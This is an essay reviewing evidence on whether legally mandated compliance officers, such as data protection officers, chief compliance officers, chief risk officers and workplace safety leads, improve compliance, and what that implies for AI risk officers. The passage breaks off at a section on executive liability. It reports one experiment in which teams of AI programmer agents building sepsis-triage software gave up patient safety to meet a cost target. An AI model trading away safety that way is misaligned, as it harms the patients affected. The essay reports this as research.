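# Do Mandated Compliance Officers Work? The Evidence and What It Implies for AI Risk Officers

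## What a designated officer is and how the effect is measured

A designated officer is a person whom an organisation is legally required to name, with stated duties for compliance, risk or safety. A large hospital in the European Union must name a data protection officer. An American investment adviser must name a chief compliance officer, a large American bank must have a chief risk officer, and every employer in California must name someone to run its injury prevention programme. The organisation must still obey the law, and the officer's job is to help it do so or to notice when it does not. Part of the appeal is that regulators cannot be in every workplace, and an employee may notice problems sooner.

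The same idea now comes up for artificial intelligence (AI). An AI risk officer would be a named person responsible for overseeing the risks of the AI that an organisation builds or uses. Such posts are too new to have much of a record, so most of the evidence has to come from the older offices. Those offices differ considerably in law, so applying a finding about one to another requires justification.

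### Four officers in law

Articles 37 to 39 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, require a data protection officer (DPO) in public bodies (courts acting as courts are exempt) and in organisations whose core activities involve large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale handling of sensitive data, such as health or criminal records. The DPO tells the organisation what the law requires, monitors whether it complies, advises on impact assessments when asked, and acts as the regulator's point of contact. The DPO can be an employee or an outside contractor, and may hold other jobs if they create no conflict of interest. The organisation must supply resources, let the DPO report directly to its highest level of management, and not instruct the DPO on how to do the work. It may not dismiss or penalise the DPO for doing the job. The EU's highest court,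 the CJEU, considered the scope of this protection in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), and the EFTA Surveillance Authority's *Written Observations* (2025) record that the issue has also come before the court of the European Free Trade Association. A DPO who thinks a project is unlawful can tell the organisation so but cannot stop it from going ahead.

Rule 206(4)-7 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires every registered investment adviser to review its compliance policies annually and to name a chief compliance officer (CCO) to administer them. FindLaw's *Compliance procedures and practices* reproduces the text. In the December 2003 release that adopted the rule, the SEC said the CCO should know the law and have enough seniority to compel colleagues to follow the policies. On paper, that is more authority than a DPO has, although the expectation appears in the release and not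 in the rule. A firm can give the title to an existing employee who keeps another job, an arrangement known as a dual role.

Nothing in the rule stops an adviser from dismissing its CCO. The SEC could have written a stronger protection, as it did for mutual funds in the same release. A mutual fund's CCO reports to the fund's board, which must approve the CCO's pay and is the only body that can remove the CCO. The fund rule also forbids the fund's managers to coerce or mislead the CCO. The SEC said it added these protections because it had seen executives at fund managers overrule their own compliance staff for business reasons.

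CCOs at advisers also face some personal liability, although the title alone does not make a CCO answerable for failing to supervise others, according to the SEC's release. Hester Peirce (2020), then an SEC commissioner, recalled the situations in which the agency had charged CCOs: they had joined in misconduct outside their compliance duties, obstructed or misled its staff, or shown a "wholesale failure" to do the job. The last ground is contested. Bloomberg Law's *The Controversy Over Compliance Officer Liability* describes a 2015 case in which the SEC charged a CCO because the firm's procedures were not reasonably designed to prevent a theft of client money; one commissioner publicly dissented. The penalties can be modest. Romeo (2022), in *SEC Penalizes a Chief Compliance Officer, Putting Spotlight on Personal Liability*, reported penalties of $150,000 for a Georgia advisory firm and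 $15,000 for its CCO. Cases against CCOs are also rare. The SEC's enforcement director counted a "handful" among more than 1,000 proceedings, the National Law Review reported.

The Federal Reserve introduced the chief risk officer (CRO) requirement when it wrote detailed rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. The Act's section on risk committees, as it stands in the U.S. Code, requires large publicly traded bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) to have a risk committee but does not mention a CRO. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* (2014) requires a CRO at companies with $100 billion or more in assets, and its *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2023) requires one at those with $50 billion to $100 billion. The CRO oversees the setting of company-wide risk limits,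 monitors whether the business keeps to them, reports weaknesses to the risk committee and must see that they are resolved promptly. The CRO reports directly to both that committee and the chief executive, and the company must set the CRO's pay so that it does not discourage an objective view of risk. The rules do not expressly let the CRO veto a loan or a trade, but the limits give the CRO some indirect control, since a trading desk that has reached its limit must stop or ask for a higher one.

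The safety mandate is the loosest of these. Since July 1991, the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Injury and Illness Prevention Program* has required every employer to keep a written programme that identifies "the person or persons with authority and responsibility" for carrying it out. The regulation sets no qualifications for that person and does not separate the role from production, so the owner of a small workshop can name herself. The programme must include a procedure for removing workers from an imminent hazard that the employer cannot fix at once. This is about as close as any of these laws comes to a power to stop work, but the duty belongs to the employer, not the named person.

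| | DPO, European Union | CCO, SEC | CRO, Federal Reserve | Safety programme head, California Department of Industrial Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must appoint | Public bodies; organisations whose core work is large-scale monitoring or large-scale use of sensitive data | Every investment adviser on the SEC's register | Bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets | Every employer |
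| Duties | Inform, advise, monitor; deal with the regulator | Administer the compliance policies | Oversee risk limits and controls; report weaknesses and see them resolved | Carry out the injury prevention programme |
| Power to stop an activity | None | No express power; the SEC expects authority to compel others to follow the policies | No express veto | No express power; authority to carry out the programme |
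| Protection from dismissal | Yes, for performing the tasks | None in the rule; at mutual funds, only the board can remove the CCO | None in the rules | None in the regulation |
| Personal liability | None in Articles 37 to 39 | Possible, though cases are rare | None in these rules | None in the regulation |

Companies classify such officers using the three lines model. In the older version, summarised in the Journal of Accountancy's *3 lines of defense model for risk management gets major update*, the first line is the managers who own a risk because they run the business that creates it, the second is the staff who monitor that risk, and the third is the internal auditors who check both. DPOs, CCOs and CROs belong to the second line. A plant manager who also heads the safety programme belongs to both the first and the second. In the current version, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA),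 the auditors' professional body, accepts that regulators may want a CRO or CCO to have a reporting line (the person or body an officer answers to) directly to the board. It adds that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting line.

### What studies count

Ideally, researchers would count every violation by an organisation, including those nobody noticed, but this is seldom possible. They can sometimes observe conduct from outside, for example by loading a thousand websites and checking which ones track visitors without consent, but that count covers only the parts of the law that can be checked from a browser.

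Recorded violations are much easier to get, because regulators, auditors and companies keep files. But a breach is recorded only if someone finds it and writes it down, so the count depends on vigilance as well as conduct. Fines are a less direct measure of conduct, because they also depend on the regulator's budget and priorities. They can arrive years after the event, and a single enormous penalty can distort an average. An organisation may have no fines because it obeyed the law or because nobody investigated it.

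Injury counts come closer to measuring the harm that safety law is meant to prevent. Deaths are hard to hide, but sprains and cuts are recorded only if the worker reports them and the employer logs them. Small workplaces may go years without a serious accident, so it is hard to tell the careful ones from the lucky ones, and diseases caused by exposure can take decades to appear. For banks, studies use measures of financial risk, such as share price volatility, the amount of borrowing or the share of loans that go bad. These figures are published regularly in a standard form. They show how risky a bank looks in ordinary times but provide little information about the rare collapse that the rules exist to prevent. They also do not measure harm to customers, since even a very stable bank can sell people products they do not need.

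### Why a simple comparison misleads

The SEC justified its rule partly by citing its experience that firms with effective compliance programmes are less likely to break securities law. That may well be true, but it would be true even if the programmes did nothing, because well-run firms tend to have both good programmes and clean records.

The bias can also run the other way, because troubled firms appoint officers. The Practice's *The Chief Compliance Officer* (2016) draws on interviews with 70 general counsels and compliance officers at large American companies. One general counsel recalled that several of the first companies to create compliance departments did so while resolving "a major mishap or high-profile problem". This is one person's recollection from a non-random sample, but the mechanism is plausible. If it is common, companies with officers will have worse histories than companies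 without them, and anyone who simply compares the two groups will wrongly blame officers for the problems that led to their appointment.

Then there is the detection effect, a rise in recorded violations because more of them are found, not because more are committed. The arithmetic is short:

recorded violations = violations committed × share detected

Suppose a company commits 100 violations a year and detects 20% of them, so it records 20. It then appoints an officer, who reduces violations to 80 and raises the share detected to 40%. The company now records 32 violations, 60% more than before, even though it commits a fifth fewer. With 80 violations, any detection rate above 25% would make the record look worse than before. An officer could also make conduct look better than it is. If the officer teaches staff to keep problems out of writing and detection drops from 20% to 10%, the company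 records only 10 violations while still committing 100. A study that relies on records therefore needs separate evidence about detection, such as who discovered each breach, or an outcome such as deaths, which an officer can hardly make more visible.

A third difficulty is that one law usually imposes several duties at once. The California Department of Industrial Relations regulation that requires employers to name a responsible person also requires them to inspect the workplace, train staff, investigate injuries and correct hazards. If injuries fell afterwards, the named person could have caused all of the drop or none of it. The SEC estimated in 2003 that as many as half of its registered investment advisers had no comprehensive written compliance programme, so those firms gained new policies and a new officer together. At banks, the CRO requirement comes with a requirement for an independent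 risk committee.

A study's result also depends on whether it measures the effect of a mandate or the effect of an officer. Some organisations ignore the mandate. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *Report on the Role of the Data Protection Officer* summarises an inquiry by 25 European data protection authorities, which found organisations without a DPO where the law required one. Other organisations already had an officer, as many large investment advisers did before 2004. Suppose a mandate leads 40% of the organisations it covers to add an officer they would not otherwise have had, and each new officer cuts violations by 10%. If all the organisations start with similar numbers of violations, the average fall is 4%. The 4% is the relevant figure for deciding whether to pass a law, and the 10% is the relevant figure for deciding whether to hire an officer.

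### Two methods that do better

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in organisations affected by a rule with the change in those not affected. For example, injuries per 1,000 workers might fall from 50 to 40 at employers covered by a new rule, and from 45 to 41 at similar employers it does not cover. The rate fell by 10 in the first group and by 4 in the second, so the estimated effect of the rule is a fall of 6. Because the method compares changes, lasting differences between the groups, such as the starting gap between 50 and 45, do not affect the estimate. The method assumes that both groups would have moved in parallel without the rule. Researchers cannot observe that directly, but they can check whether the two groups moved together in the years before the rule.

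A mandate helps here because the law sets the appointment date. When companies choose for themselves, many may appoint an officer just after a scandal, when violations are unusually high and likely to fall on their own, and difference-in-differences would attribute that fall to the officer. However, the method doesn't correct for the detection effect. Comparing the company whose recorded violations rose from 20 to 32 with one that stayed at 20 gives an estimated effect of 12 extra violations, even though the officer prevented 20. The method also doesn't separate the officer's effect from that of other duties that begin on the same day.

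Regression discontinuity compares organisations just above and just below the size at which a rule applies. A bank with $51 billion in assets is much like one with $49 billion, except that the Federal Reserve requires the larger one to have a CRO. If risk drops abruptly at $50 billion, the rules that start there are the likely cause. A change at $100 billion, where requirements on liquidity (a bank's ability to pay what it owes on time) start, would not show the effect of CROs, because banks just below that size must already have one. The method is also limited because few banks are close to either threshold, some may limit their growth to stay below one, and a result for banks of about $50 billion may not hold for a bank forty times larger.

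The wording of a law therefore strongly affects how well researchers can measure its effects. Economists have used the numerical thresholds in the Dodd-Frank rules to study whether risk committees and CROs make banks safer. The European Union applied the DPO requirement to "large scale" processing without giving a figure, so there is no clear cutoff around which to compare companies. California's regulation covers every employer, so the state has no unregulated comparison group. Researchers have to look to other states, or to differences in how far Californian employers complied.

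## The case that a named officer improves compliance

Supporters of designated officers argue that employees neglect compliance duties unless those duties are somebody's main job. Most employees have other work. A sales manager has a revenue target and an engineer has a release date, and obeying data protection law is an extra task for both.

The compliance profession makes this case most directly. The Ethics Resource Center's *Leading Corporate Integrity*, a paper by five nonprofit organisations that serve ethics and compliance officers, warns that a compliance programme may "fail for lack of leadership" if the company names nobody to run it. These organisations have an obvious interest in that conclusion. They limit their claim to officers with authority, resources and access to the board, and write that an officer who is only window dressing "likely does more harm than good".

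### When everyone is responsible

The sociological version of the argument goes back to Max Weber, who held that executives should appoint specialists to pursue specialised goals. The provision on risk officers in the EU's code of practice for AI developers follows similar logic. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) applied Weber's idea to efforts to bring more women and Black Americans into management. They argued that when such efforts are "everyone's responsibility but no one's primary responsibility", managers with production quotas and financial targets neglect them.

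They tested this using data from 708 private US workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Employers' annual reports to the federal government gave the race and sex of their managers, and a survey of personnel managers showed when each workplace adopted or dropped any of seven kinds of diversity programme. Using an approach close to difference-in-differences, they compared each workplace before and after adoption, allowing for national trends and for changes in factors such as its size and local labour market.

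Three of the programmes assign responsibility to someone: full-time diversity staff, a diversity committee, and an affirmative action plan, which sets annual goals and normally has an officer in charge. Two others, training and performance evaluations, are meant to change how managers behave. The remaining two, networking and mentoring, had mixed results. The table shows how the odds that a manager belonged to each group changed after each programme was adopted.

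| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Diversity training | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
| Evaluating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear change | −8% |

A group's odds are the share of managers who belong to it divided by the share who do not. For a small group, the odds and the share change by nearly the same percentage, so the 14% gain for Black men meant a rise from about 2.1% of managers to 2.4%. Assigning responsibility clearly worked better than training or evaluation, but the absolute gains were small. Training also did more for white women in workplaces where a person or committee was already responsible for diversity.

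The researchers measured workforce composition, not violations. A company can promote more women and still break discrimination law, and an officer who is good at widening recruitment may be unable to stop a profitable illegal practice. But headcounts largely avoid the detection effect, because closer scrutiny by an officer does not increase the number of Black managers counted. Employers could inflate the headcounts by relabeling junior jobs as management, but the results held when the researchers dropped workplaces with sudden jumps.

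The study also provides clearer evidence for assigning responsibility than for assigning it to one person, since committees did better than full-time staff for women and about as well for Black men.

Kalev and colleagues' evidence on mandates is weaker still. In 1971 the federal government ordered its contractors to write affirmative action plans and put a staff member in charge of them. Becoming a contractor had no direct positive effect on any of the three groups, perhaps because employers improved their numbers before bidding. Full-time diversity staff raised the odds for Black women by about 8% at contractors and 23% at other employers, and for Black men by about 10% and 27%. The effects may be larger at other employers because those who appoint such staff without legal pressure are more serious about the goal. The results were similar when Kalev and colleagues looked only at workplaces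 that eventually adopted each programme, so lasting differences between adopters and other employers are a less likely explanation. But an employer that became more committed in a particular year might have both appointed staff and promoted more women as a result.

A recent experiment isolates the problem of shared responsibility more cleanly, although it studied AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision) rather than companies. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Teams gave up more safety than a single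 agent working alone, and across the models tested, the share of sepsis cases their software caught was about 24 percentage points lower.

The researchers then had the manager name one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any file. The share of cases caught rose by about 26 percentage points. Testing the finished system, discovering the harm and trying to fix it accounted for 76% of the gain. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, which is consistent with the argument about shared responsibility. Requiring programmers to take their concerns to the manager did not reliably close it either. That result raises doubts about offices like the DPO's, because a DPO can report a problem but has no power to fix it.

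The safety lead worked well on three of the five models and less reliably on the other two. In a second task, building a news recommender, a lead helped consistently only when the manager also wrote a safety specification for the whole team. All the models were versions of Anthropic's Claude. The agents had no pay or careers to protect, so the experiment leaves out much of what makes it hard for an employee to challenge a boss.

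### What privacy officers say gives them influence

The other arguments concern what an officer can do once in the job. The best source on these is Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy in Europe* (2013), which drew on more than 60 interviews in North America and Europe, mostly with the heads of privacy at large companies. The project later became a book, *Privacy on the Ground*. Bamberger and Mulligan chose their interviewees by asking regulators, academics, lawyers, advocates and journalists who led the field. They wanted to learn what well-regarded companies did, and said the answers would not describe companies in general.

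One argument is that an officer who reports directly to the board can bypass the managers who normally pass bad news up and have reasons to soften it. This is why the Ethics Resource Center asks for "direct, unfiltered access to the board" and wants only the board to decide whether to dismiss the officer. Directors have some reason to listen, since a Delaware court indicated in *Caremark* (1996) that they could be personally liable if they failed to ensure that the company had adequate reporting systems. All the German DPOs in the interviews had regular contact with their boards. One gave each board member an hour of training in person. Another said it helped to have a board member responsible for privacy, because the rest were "number driven" and now someone was asking them to slow down.

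A named officer also gives the regulator a company insider to question. In the German interviews, though, the officers usually initiated contact. One met the lead regulator every six weeks to two months, and several presented new products before launch. Some brought managers who had ignored their advice, so that the managers could hear the objection from the regulator. Officers also used the meetings in the company's interest, to head off bad publicity and explain industry's difficulties. One made a point of never bringing the regulator a question without a solution.

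Written advice could matter even when the officer cannot block a decision. If an officer warns in writing that a project is unlawful, managers may drop or change it because they could not easily say later that they did not know. This depends on the officer being willing to write the warning down and on someone, such as a regulator or a court, reading it later. The interviews offer only indirect support. One DPO said that the business was "relatively free to decide also against our recommendations", and another stressed that the real responsibility stayed with management. Bamberger and Mulligan did not test whether managers with a written warning on file behaved differently, so this mechanism is plausible but has little evidence.

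Officers were more emphatic about the need for expertise and allies. One German DPO recalled writing fifteen policies and guidelines in a day, early in the job. They had "absolutely no effect", because the DPO had nobody in the business units to put them into practice. Most of the German companies in the study had since placed people with privacy training in those units, from four in one company to 300 in another. These employees heard about projects while the designs could still change. At one company, the privacy office made its approval a condition of the existing process for funding new software, which let it stop projects even though it had no legal power to do so.

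American privacy officers instead attributed their authority to US privacy law giving companies so little guidance that senior managers deferred to the officer's judgement about what customers would accept. The officers spent about half their time with people outside the company, including regulators, privacy advocates and other privacy officers, and used what they learned to argue for changes inside it. However, Waldman (2017) argues in *Designing Without Privacy* that chief privacy officers may set policy at the top but cannot make it part of a company's routine on their own.

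### Germany's long-standing officers

German law required many companies to have a data protection officer (DPO) long before the GDPR did. At the time of the interviews, the duty covered any company where more than nine employees processed personal data by computer. The law also guaranteed the officer's independence and required the company to provide staff, money and training. Several DPOs said this independence let them contradict managers. It also had a drawback, because a few DPOs kept all their privacy staff in a central unit, thinking people inside the business could not judge it independently. The German officers also spent more time on legal compliance than the American officers did.

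Yet the mandate alone did not produce strong officers. One interviewee guessed that more than half of companies had no DPO because regulators seldom checked. Other companies appointed an outside contractor, and some DPOs said this was because a contractor is easier to get rid of than a protected employee. A privacy officer in another country said their company had outsourced its German DPO and that they did not know the contractor's name. According to the interviewees, German DPOs gained much of their power only after privacy scandals and new breach-disclosure laws made failures public, and the mandate then gave them a standard to cite.

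The comparison between countries also suggests that other factors matter more than a mandate. Mulligan and Bamberger's *Why Are German and U.S. Practices so Similar* reported that privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States, which have very different privacy laws. Spain had one of Europe's strictest privacy laws and a regulator that could impose large fines, but its officers had smaller staffs and weaker links to the board.

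This evidence cannot show an effect on violations. Bamberger and Mulligan sought out officers with a reputation for success, so an officer whose company ignored all advice was unlikely to be in the sample. They did not count violations, and they had no comparison group of similar companies without an officer. The interviewees were also describing the value of their own work, which is also a problem in surveys of DPOs' benefits, including a French one discussed later. The interviews make it credible that a capable officer can change a product before launch, but they don't show how often this happens at companies that appointed an officer only because the law required it.

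### What the view predicts

If officers improve compliance, a mandate that leads organisations to add one should reduce harms that are hard to hide. Deaths at work should fall faster than at similar employers outside the mandate, and fewer websites should track visitors without consent. Recorded violations might rise at first because officers detect more of them. In that case, companies should find a larger share of the violations themselves, and find them sooner.

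Organisations usually introduce policies and training when they appoint an officer. If the officer adds to their effect, an organisation with the same policies and training but nobody in charge of them should do worse. There should also be evidence that the officer changed decisions, such as products that a company redesigned or delayed after the officer objected.

Finally, the benefit should grow with the officer's authority, staff and access to the board, and be close to zero where the title goes to an overworked manager or a distant contractor. This makes it easy for supporters to explain away bad results by saying the officer lacked authority. That defends the claim that a good officer helps, but not a mandate, which has to be judged by the officers organisations appoint in response to it.

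## The case that a mandated officer is mostly a symbol

A regulator can easily check whether a company has named an officer, but checking whether the officer makes any difference is much harder. Sceptics think many companies take advantage of this by making the appointment and carrying on as before. Sociologists call it symbolic compliance when a company adopts a structure that looks like compliance without changing the conduct the law targets.

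### From vague law to accepted symbol

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the argument from American civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination at work but did not clearly define it. As Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, a podcast episode on Edelman's research, explains, employers therefore had to decide for themselves what the law meant and how to measure whether they were obeying it. Edelman (2016) gave the full theory in the book *Working Law*. In outline:

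1. A legislature passes a law with a broad aim and leaves its key terms vague.
2. Compliance professionals, such as lawyers and personnel managers, work out what the law requires in practice. They tend to favour readings that suit managers, with little disruption and a low risk of lawsuits.
3. Companies adopt visible structures based on those readings, such as a written policy, a training course or a diversity office.
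4. Once most large companies have these structures, judges and regulators start to accept them as evidence that a company obeys the law.
5. A company can then satisfy a court without treating anyone differently, and so has less reason to change.

Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the companies the law is supposed to control end up shaping what it means. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, since a personnel manager may sincerely believe that a training course is what the law requires.

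The fourth step matters most for mandates. A powerless office wastes some money, but it does more harm if a court accepts it in place of evidence about conduct. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) adds that lawmakers sometimes write companies' own structures into statutes. A duty to name an officer could be an example, since many large companies had privacy and risk chiefs before any law required them. But neither the GDPR nor the SEC's rule excuses a violation because the organisation had an officer, so Edelman's argument applies to those laws only if regulators enforce them less strictly than they are written.

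Edelman cited diversity offices as an example of ineffective structures, but the gains that Kalev and colleagues found suggest that these offices were not empty symbols on average. The smaller gains for Black managers at federal contractors, which had a legal duty to act, fit Edelman's theory better.

### The reward for looking compliant

Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) points to a more direct incentive. In many fields, American law reduces or removes a company's liability if it can show that it had an "effective" compliance programme. Under federal sentencing guidelines, such a programme can cut a criminal fine by as much as 95%, according to Soltes's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2018). Soltes gives the example of a company with more than 5,000 employees whose staff cause a $10 million loss. Its fine would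 normally be between $20 million and $40 million, but with an effective programme it would be between $4 million and $8 million.

Krawiec argued that companies can easily copy the outward signs of a good programme, and that courts struggle to tell whether a programme works, especially after the event. The guidelines say that failing to prevent the offence in question does not, by itself, make a programme ineffective. That is reasonable, since even a good programme will miss some offences, but it also means that a bad programme can still be judged effective after failing to prevent one.

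A company might prefer a programme that doesn't work because breaking the law can be profitable if penalties are low or detection is unlikely. Managers might also prefer one because they may collect the gains, for example as bonuses, while shareholders pay most of the fines. An officer may also give executives someone else to blame. Krawiec therefore expected too little deterrence, and also a lot of waste, because honest companies have to buy the same structures to avoid harsh treatment if an employee breaks the law.

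Companies often do not know whether their compliance programmes work. Soltes reports a survey of compliance officers in which 70% of firms tried to measure the effect of their programmes, but only half of those were reasonably confident they were doing it properly. Most firms judged their training by the share of employees who completed it, which Soltes compares to judging a teacher by how many students hand in the final exam. But Soltes is more hopeful than Krawiec, and thinks prosecutors could identify sham programmes by analysing data from whistleblower hotlines, training and disciplinary cases.

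Krawiec thought most managers genuinely wanted to prevent violations, and she did not claim that most companies were faking compliance. Her evidence concerned codes of conduct and compliance programmes as a whole, so it applies to officers only indirectly.

### Privacy staff in technology companies

Waldman's *Industry Unbound* (2021) gives the most detailed account of how a sincere officer can become a symbol. It draws on nearly four years of interviews, surveys and observation at technology companies. Northeastern Law's *In Industry Unbound, Waldman Exposes how Big Tech Systematically Undermines Our Privacy* (2021) notes that the research included time embedded in companies. Waldman interviewed software engineers as well as privacy professionals, and so could compare what the privacy office intended with what the people building the products did.

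The companies employed capable, well-meaning privacy staff but limited their influence and used their work to support data collection, according to a review of the book in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Employees often had a narrow idea of privacy, and many had false beliefs about what their company was doing, Waldman said in an interview for the University of Notre Dame's *When Privacy is a Facade for Data Extraction*. Privacy professionals tended to judge progress by how much they had done to turn legal duties into checklists and other compliance tools. A privacy team could therefore believe it was succeeding while the products collected as much data as before. Waldman told Axios, for *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), that audits, training and impact assessments are often "really just window dressing".

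Waldman also described regulators accepting industry practice as the standard, as in Edelman's fourth step. Some settlements with the US Federal Trade Commission require a company's encryption to be consistent with "industry standards". A company can meet that requirement with weak practices if most of the industry has them too.

Waldman's findings are much bleaker than Bamberger and Mulligan's, but the two are compatible. Bamberger and Mulligan relied mainly on well-regarded officers, while Waldman also asked engineers, some of whom may have had little contact with the privacy office. Technology companies that earn money from personal data are also a hard case. A hospital's DPO may meet less resistance because the hospital does not depend on selling advertisements.

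Waldman's fieldwork shows how a privacy office can fail, but not how much worse the products would have been without one, because he did not compare violations at companies with and without privacy officers. He also accepts that many privacy professionals work hard to protect consumers. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove, who interviewed Waldman for TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview*, agreed that privacy programmes have significant shortcomings but thought they were generally good.

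Griffith (2020), in *Agency, Authority, and Compliance*, makes almost the opposite complaint. Compliance officers owe their jobs and much of their authority to regulators, so he thinks they tend to act as the government's agents inside the company and enforce wishes that no legislature has made law. In an extreme case from 2018, the Chinese telecoms company ZTE had to accept a team of compliance coordinators chosen by the US Department of Commerce and answerable to it for ten years. Griffith wants compliance officers to answer to the company's lawyers instead. If Griffith is right about the officers' loyalties, they are more than symbols. But he also writes that the effect of stronger compliance departments is "unknown and largely untested".

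### Officers who have to earn their standing

An officer appointed for show may still want to do the job. In *Legitimating the legitimate*, Treviño, den Nieuwenboer and colleagues (2014) interviewed 40 ethics and compliance officers and used grounded theory, which means building an explanation from the interviews instead of testing an existing one. Most of the officers' organisations had hired them to answer outside criticism, and the officers found that colleagues doubted whether the job was worthwhile.

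Part of the trouble was that nothing happens when an ethics officer does very well, which makes it hard to ask for a bigger budget, den Nieuwenboer explained in Diepenbrock's *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* (2017). Some officers instead reported how many employees they had trained or how many calls the ethics hotline had received. But more calls could mean that employees trust the hotline or that they are seeing more misconduct, which is the detection effect again. Other officers avoided the word "ethics" and talked about business principles or integrity.

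An officer who stops saying "ethics" may be doing what Edelman described, translating a legal duty into terms that managers find comfortable, but may also be gaining the trust needed to stop a bad project later. Treviño and colleagues leaned towards the second reading and recommended that companies give officers better conditions for earning legitimacy. Their 2024 follow-up, *Growth Through Ethical Role Identity Work*, reported that colleagues often found ethics officers threatening, but that officers developed ways of handling this and grew into the role.

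So a post that begins as a symbol can gain substance as its holder gains allies. Silbey and a co-author's observations of safety practices at several sites partly support this. They found that people inside an organisation could see the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, depending on their expertise, their authority and how steady their contact with the regulator was. An officer with authority and regular contact may therefore treat the law quite differently from one without them. Still, neither project measured whether violations fell. The 40 officers were describing their own struggle for influence, and the sample may have missed officers who gave up and left.

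### When an officer makes things worse

The most worrying study, *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017), examined 157 large US banks from 1995 to 2010. It suggests that appointing an officer can increase the risk the officer is supposed to control. That would be worse than a mandate for purely symbolic officers, which would be expensive but mostly harmless. Dobbin had also worked on the study that found benefits from diversity staff.

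They looked at derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or an interest rate. Banks with a CRO were substantially more likely to use the riskier kinds (credit derivatives, swaps, and options traded privately instead of on an exchange), but not futures and forwards, which are older and safer. The University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, gave JPMorgan as an example. The bank's credit derivatives more than doubled in the year after it promoted a CRO in 2002, and by 2008 they were more than 20 times their 2002 level. The whole market in credit derivatives grew enormously over those years, so this increase does not measure the CRO's effect.

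Pernell and colleagues offered two explanations, the first of which is about what risk experts wanted. Banks had valued these experts in the crises of the 1980s, but their warnings seemed less useful in the boom of the 1990s. The experts responded by promising to maximise risk-adjusted returns, which means judging a trade by its profit relative to its risk. By this measure, a very risky trade is acceptable if its expected profit is high enough. Pernell said in a Newswise release that CROs came to believe a bank's margin for error did not serve shareholders, and used derivatives to bring risk up to the allowable limits.

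The researchers call the second explanation organisational licensing. Once a bank had a senior executive in charge of risk, managers on the trading desks may have felt that somebody else was handling it and policed their own trades less. American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* (2007) reported a banker's warning at the time against abdicating responsibility to the risk officer. Licensing reverses the argument that people neglect a duty they all share, because here they neglect it once it is assigned to someone else. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis experiment, a safety lead still had a net benefit despite any slackening by the other AI agents, but those agents had no bonuses at stake.

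The obvious objection is that banks may have hired CROs because they planned to take more risk. *CROs mean more debt, says study*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, describes research by Hoyt and Liebenberg that linked CRO announcements at 26 US companies to higher debt. The article suggested that a new CRO might be a sign of weakness. If so, some companies appoint a CRO because they are already risky. Pernell and colleagues' result for futures and forwards weakens the objection a little, because a bank that was simply expanding its trading would probably have bought more of those too. The result does not address the possibility that banks hired CROs specifically to prepare for the newer products.

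Larger holdings also do not always mean a riskier bank, because banks can use derivatives to offset risks as well as to add them. A bank that has become better at measuring risk may sensibly decide to take more of it. And holdings alone cannot show whether CROs promoted the derivatives or traders became careless, though the remedies would differ. A bank could change the CRO's goals if the CRO was promoting derivatives, but if traders had become careless, it would have to keep them responsible for their own risks.

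CROs also had different goals. In *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes studied 15 large banks in 2006 and 2007 and found CROs torn between policing the business and being its partner. Some wanted to give expert advice on major decisions, while others wanted to build risk into how the bank measured performance. Many Canadian banks also appointed CROs before the crisis but had far less trouble with derivatives. Pernell has called this a puzzle and suggested that Canadian CROs may have had different aims, or that chief executives and investors kept them under better control.

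The study is also weaker evidence about mandates than it first appears, because the laws of the early 2000s told companies to manage risk and fraud better but did not require a CRO. Banks promoted risk experts to show they were taking those laws seriously. The Federal Reserve's later conditions on a CRO's duties, reporting line and pay might prevent some of what happened before 2008. But they might not prevent licensing, because a more powerful CRO could make traders feel even safer leaving risk to somebody else.

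### What the view predicts

If mandated officers are mostly symbols, we would expect a mandate to produce many appointments, policies and training records but little change in deaths at work or in the number of websites that track visitors without consent. Any improvement would be mostly in things an inspector can easily check, such as whether a website has a privacy notice, and profitable violations would continue. Organisations that appoint an officer only because the law requires it would do worse than those that choose to. Recorded violations would not rise much, because a powerless officer finds few. Regulators and courts would also treat organisations with officers more leniently than those without for the same offence.

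The licensing argument leads to a stronger prediction, that conduct will get worse after an appointment, especially among managers whose pay rewards risk. A mandate is a good way to test this because it also applies to banks that had no plans to expand. If risk rises at those banks too, licensing becomes more plausible, but if it rises only at banks that chose to appoint a CRO, their plans are the better explanation. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* (2019) used the Dodd-Frank mandate in this way and found no causal effect on risk in either direction.

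## The case for liable executives and outside inspectors instead

Some critics of officer mandates think the compliance officer is the wrong person to regulate. Compliance officers seldom decide whether to launch a product or how much to spend on safety, so a rule about them puts little pressure on the people who do. On this view, executives change their behaviour when they are personally liable for the result or when outsiders inspect the company.

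### How Britain ties duties to executives

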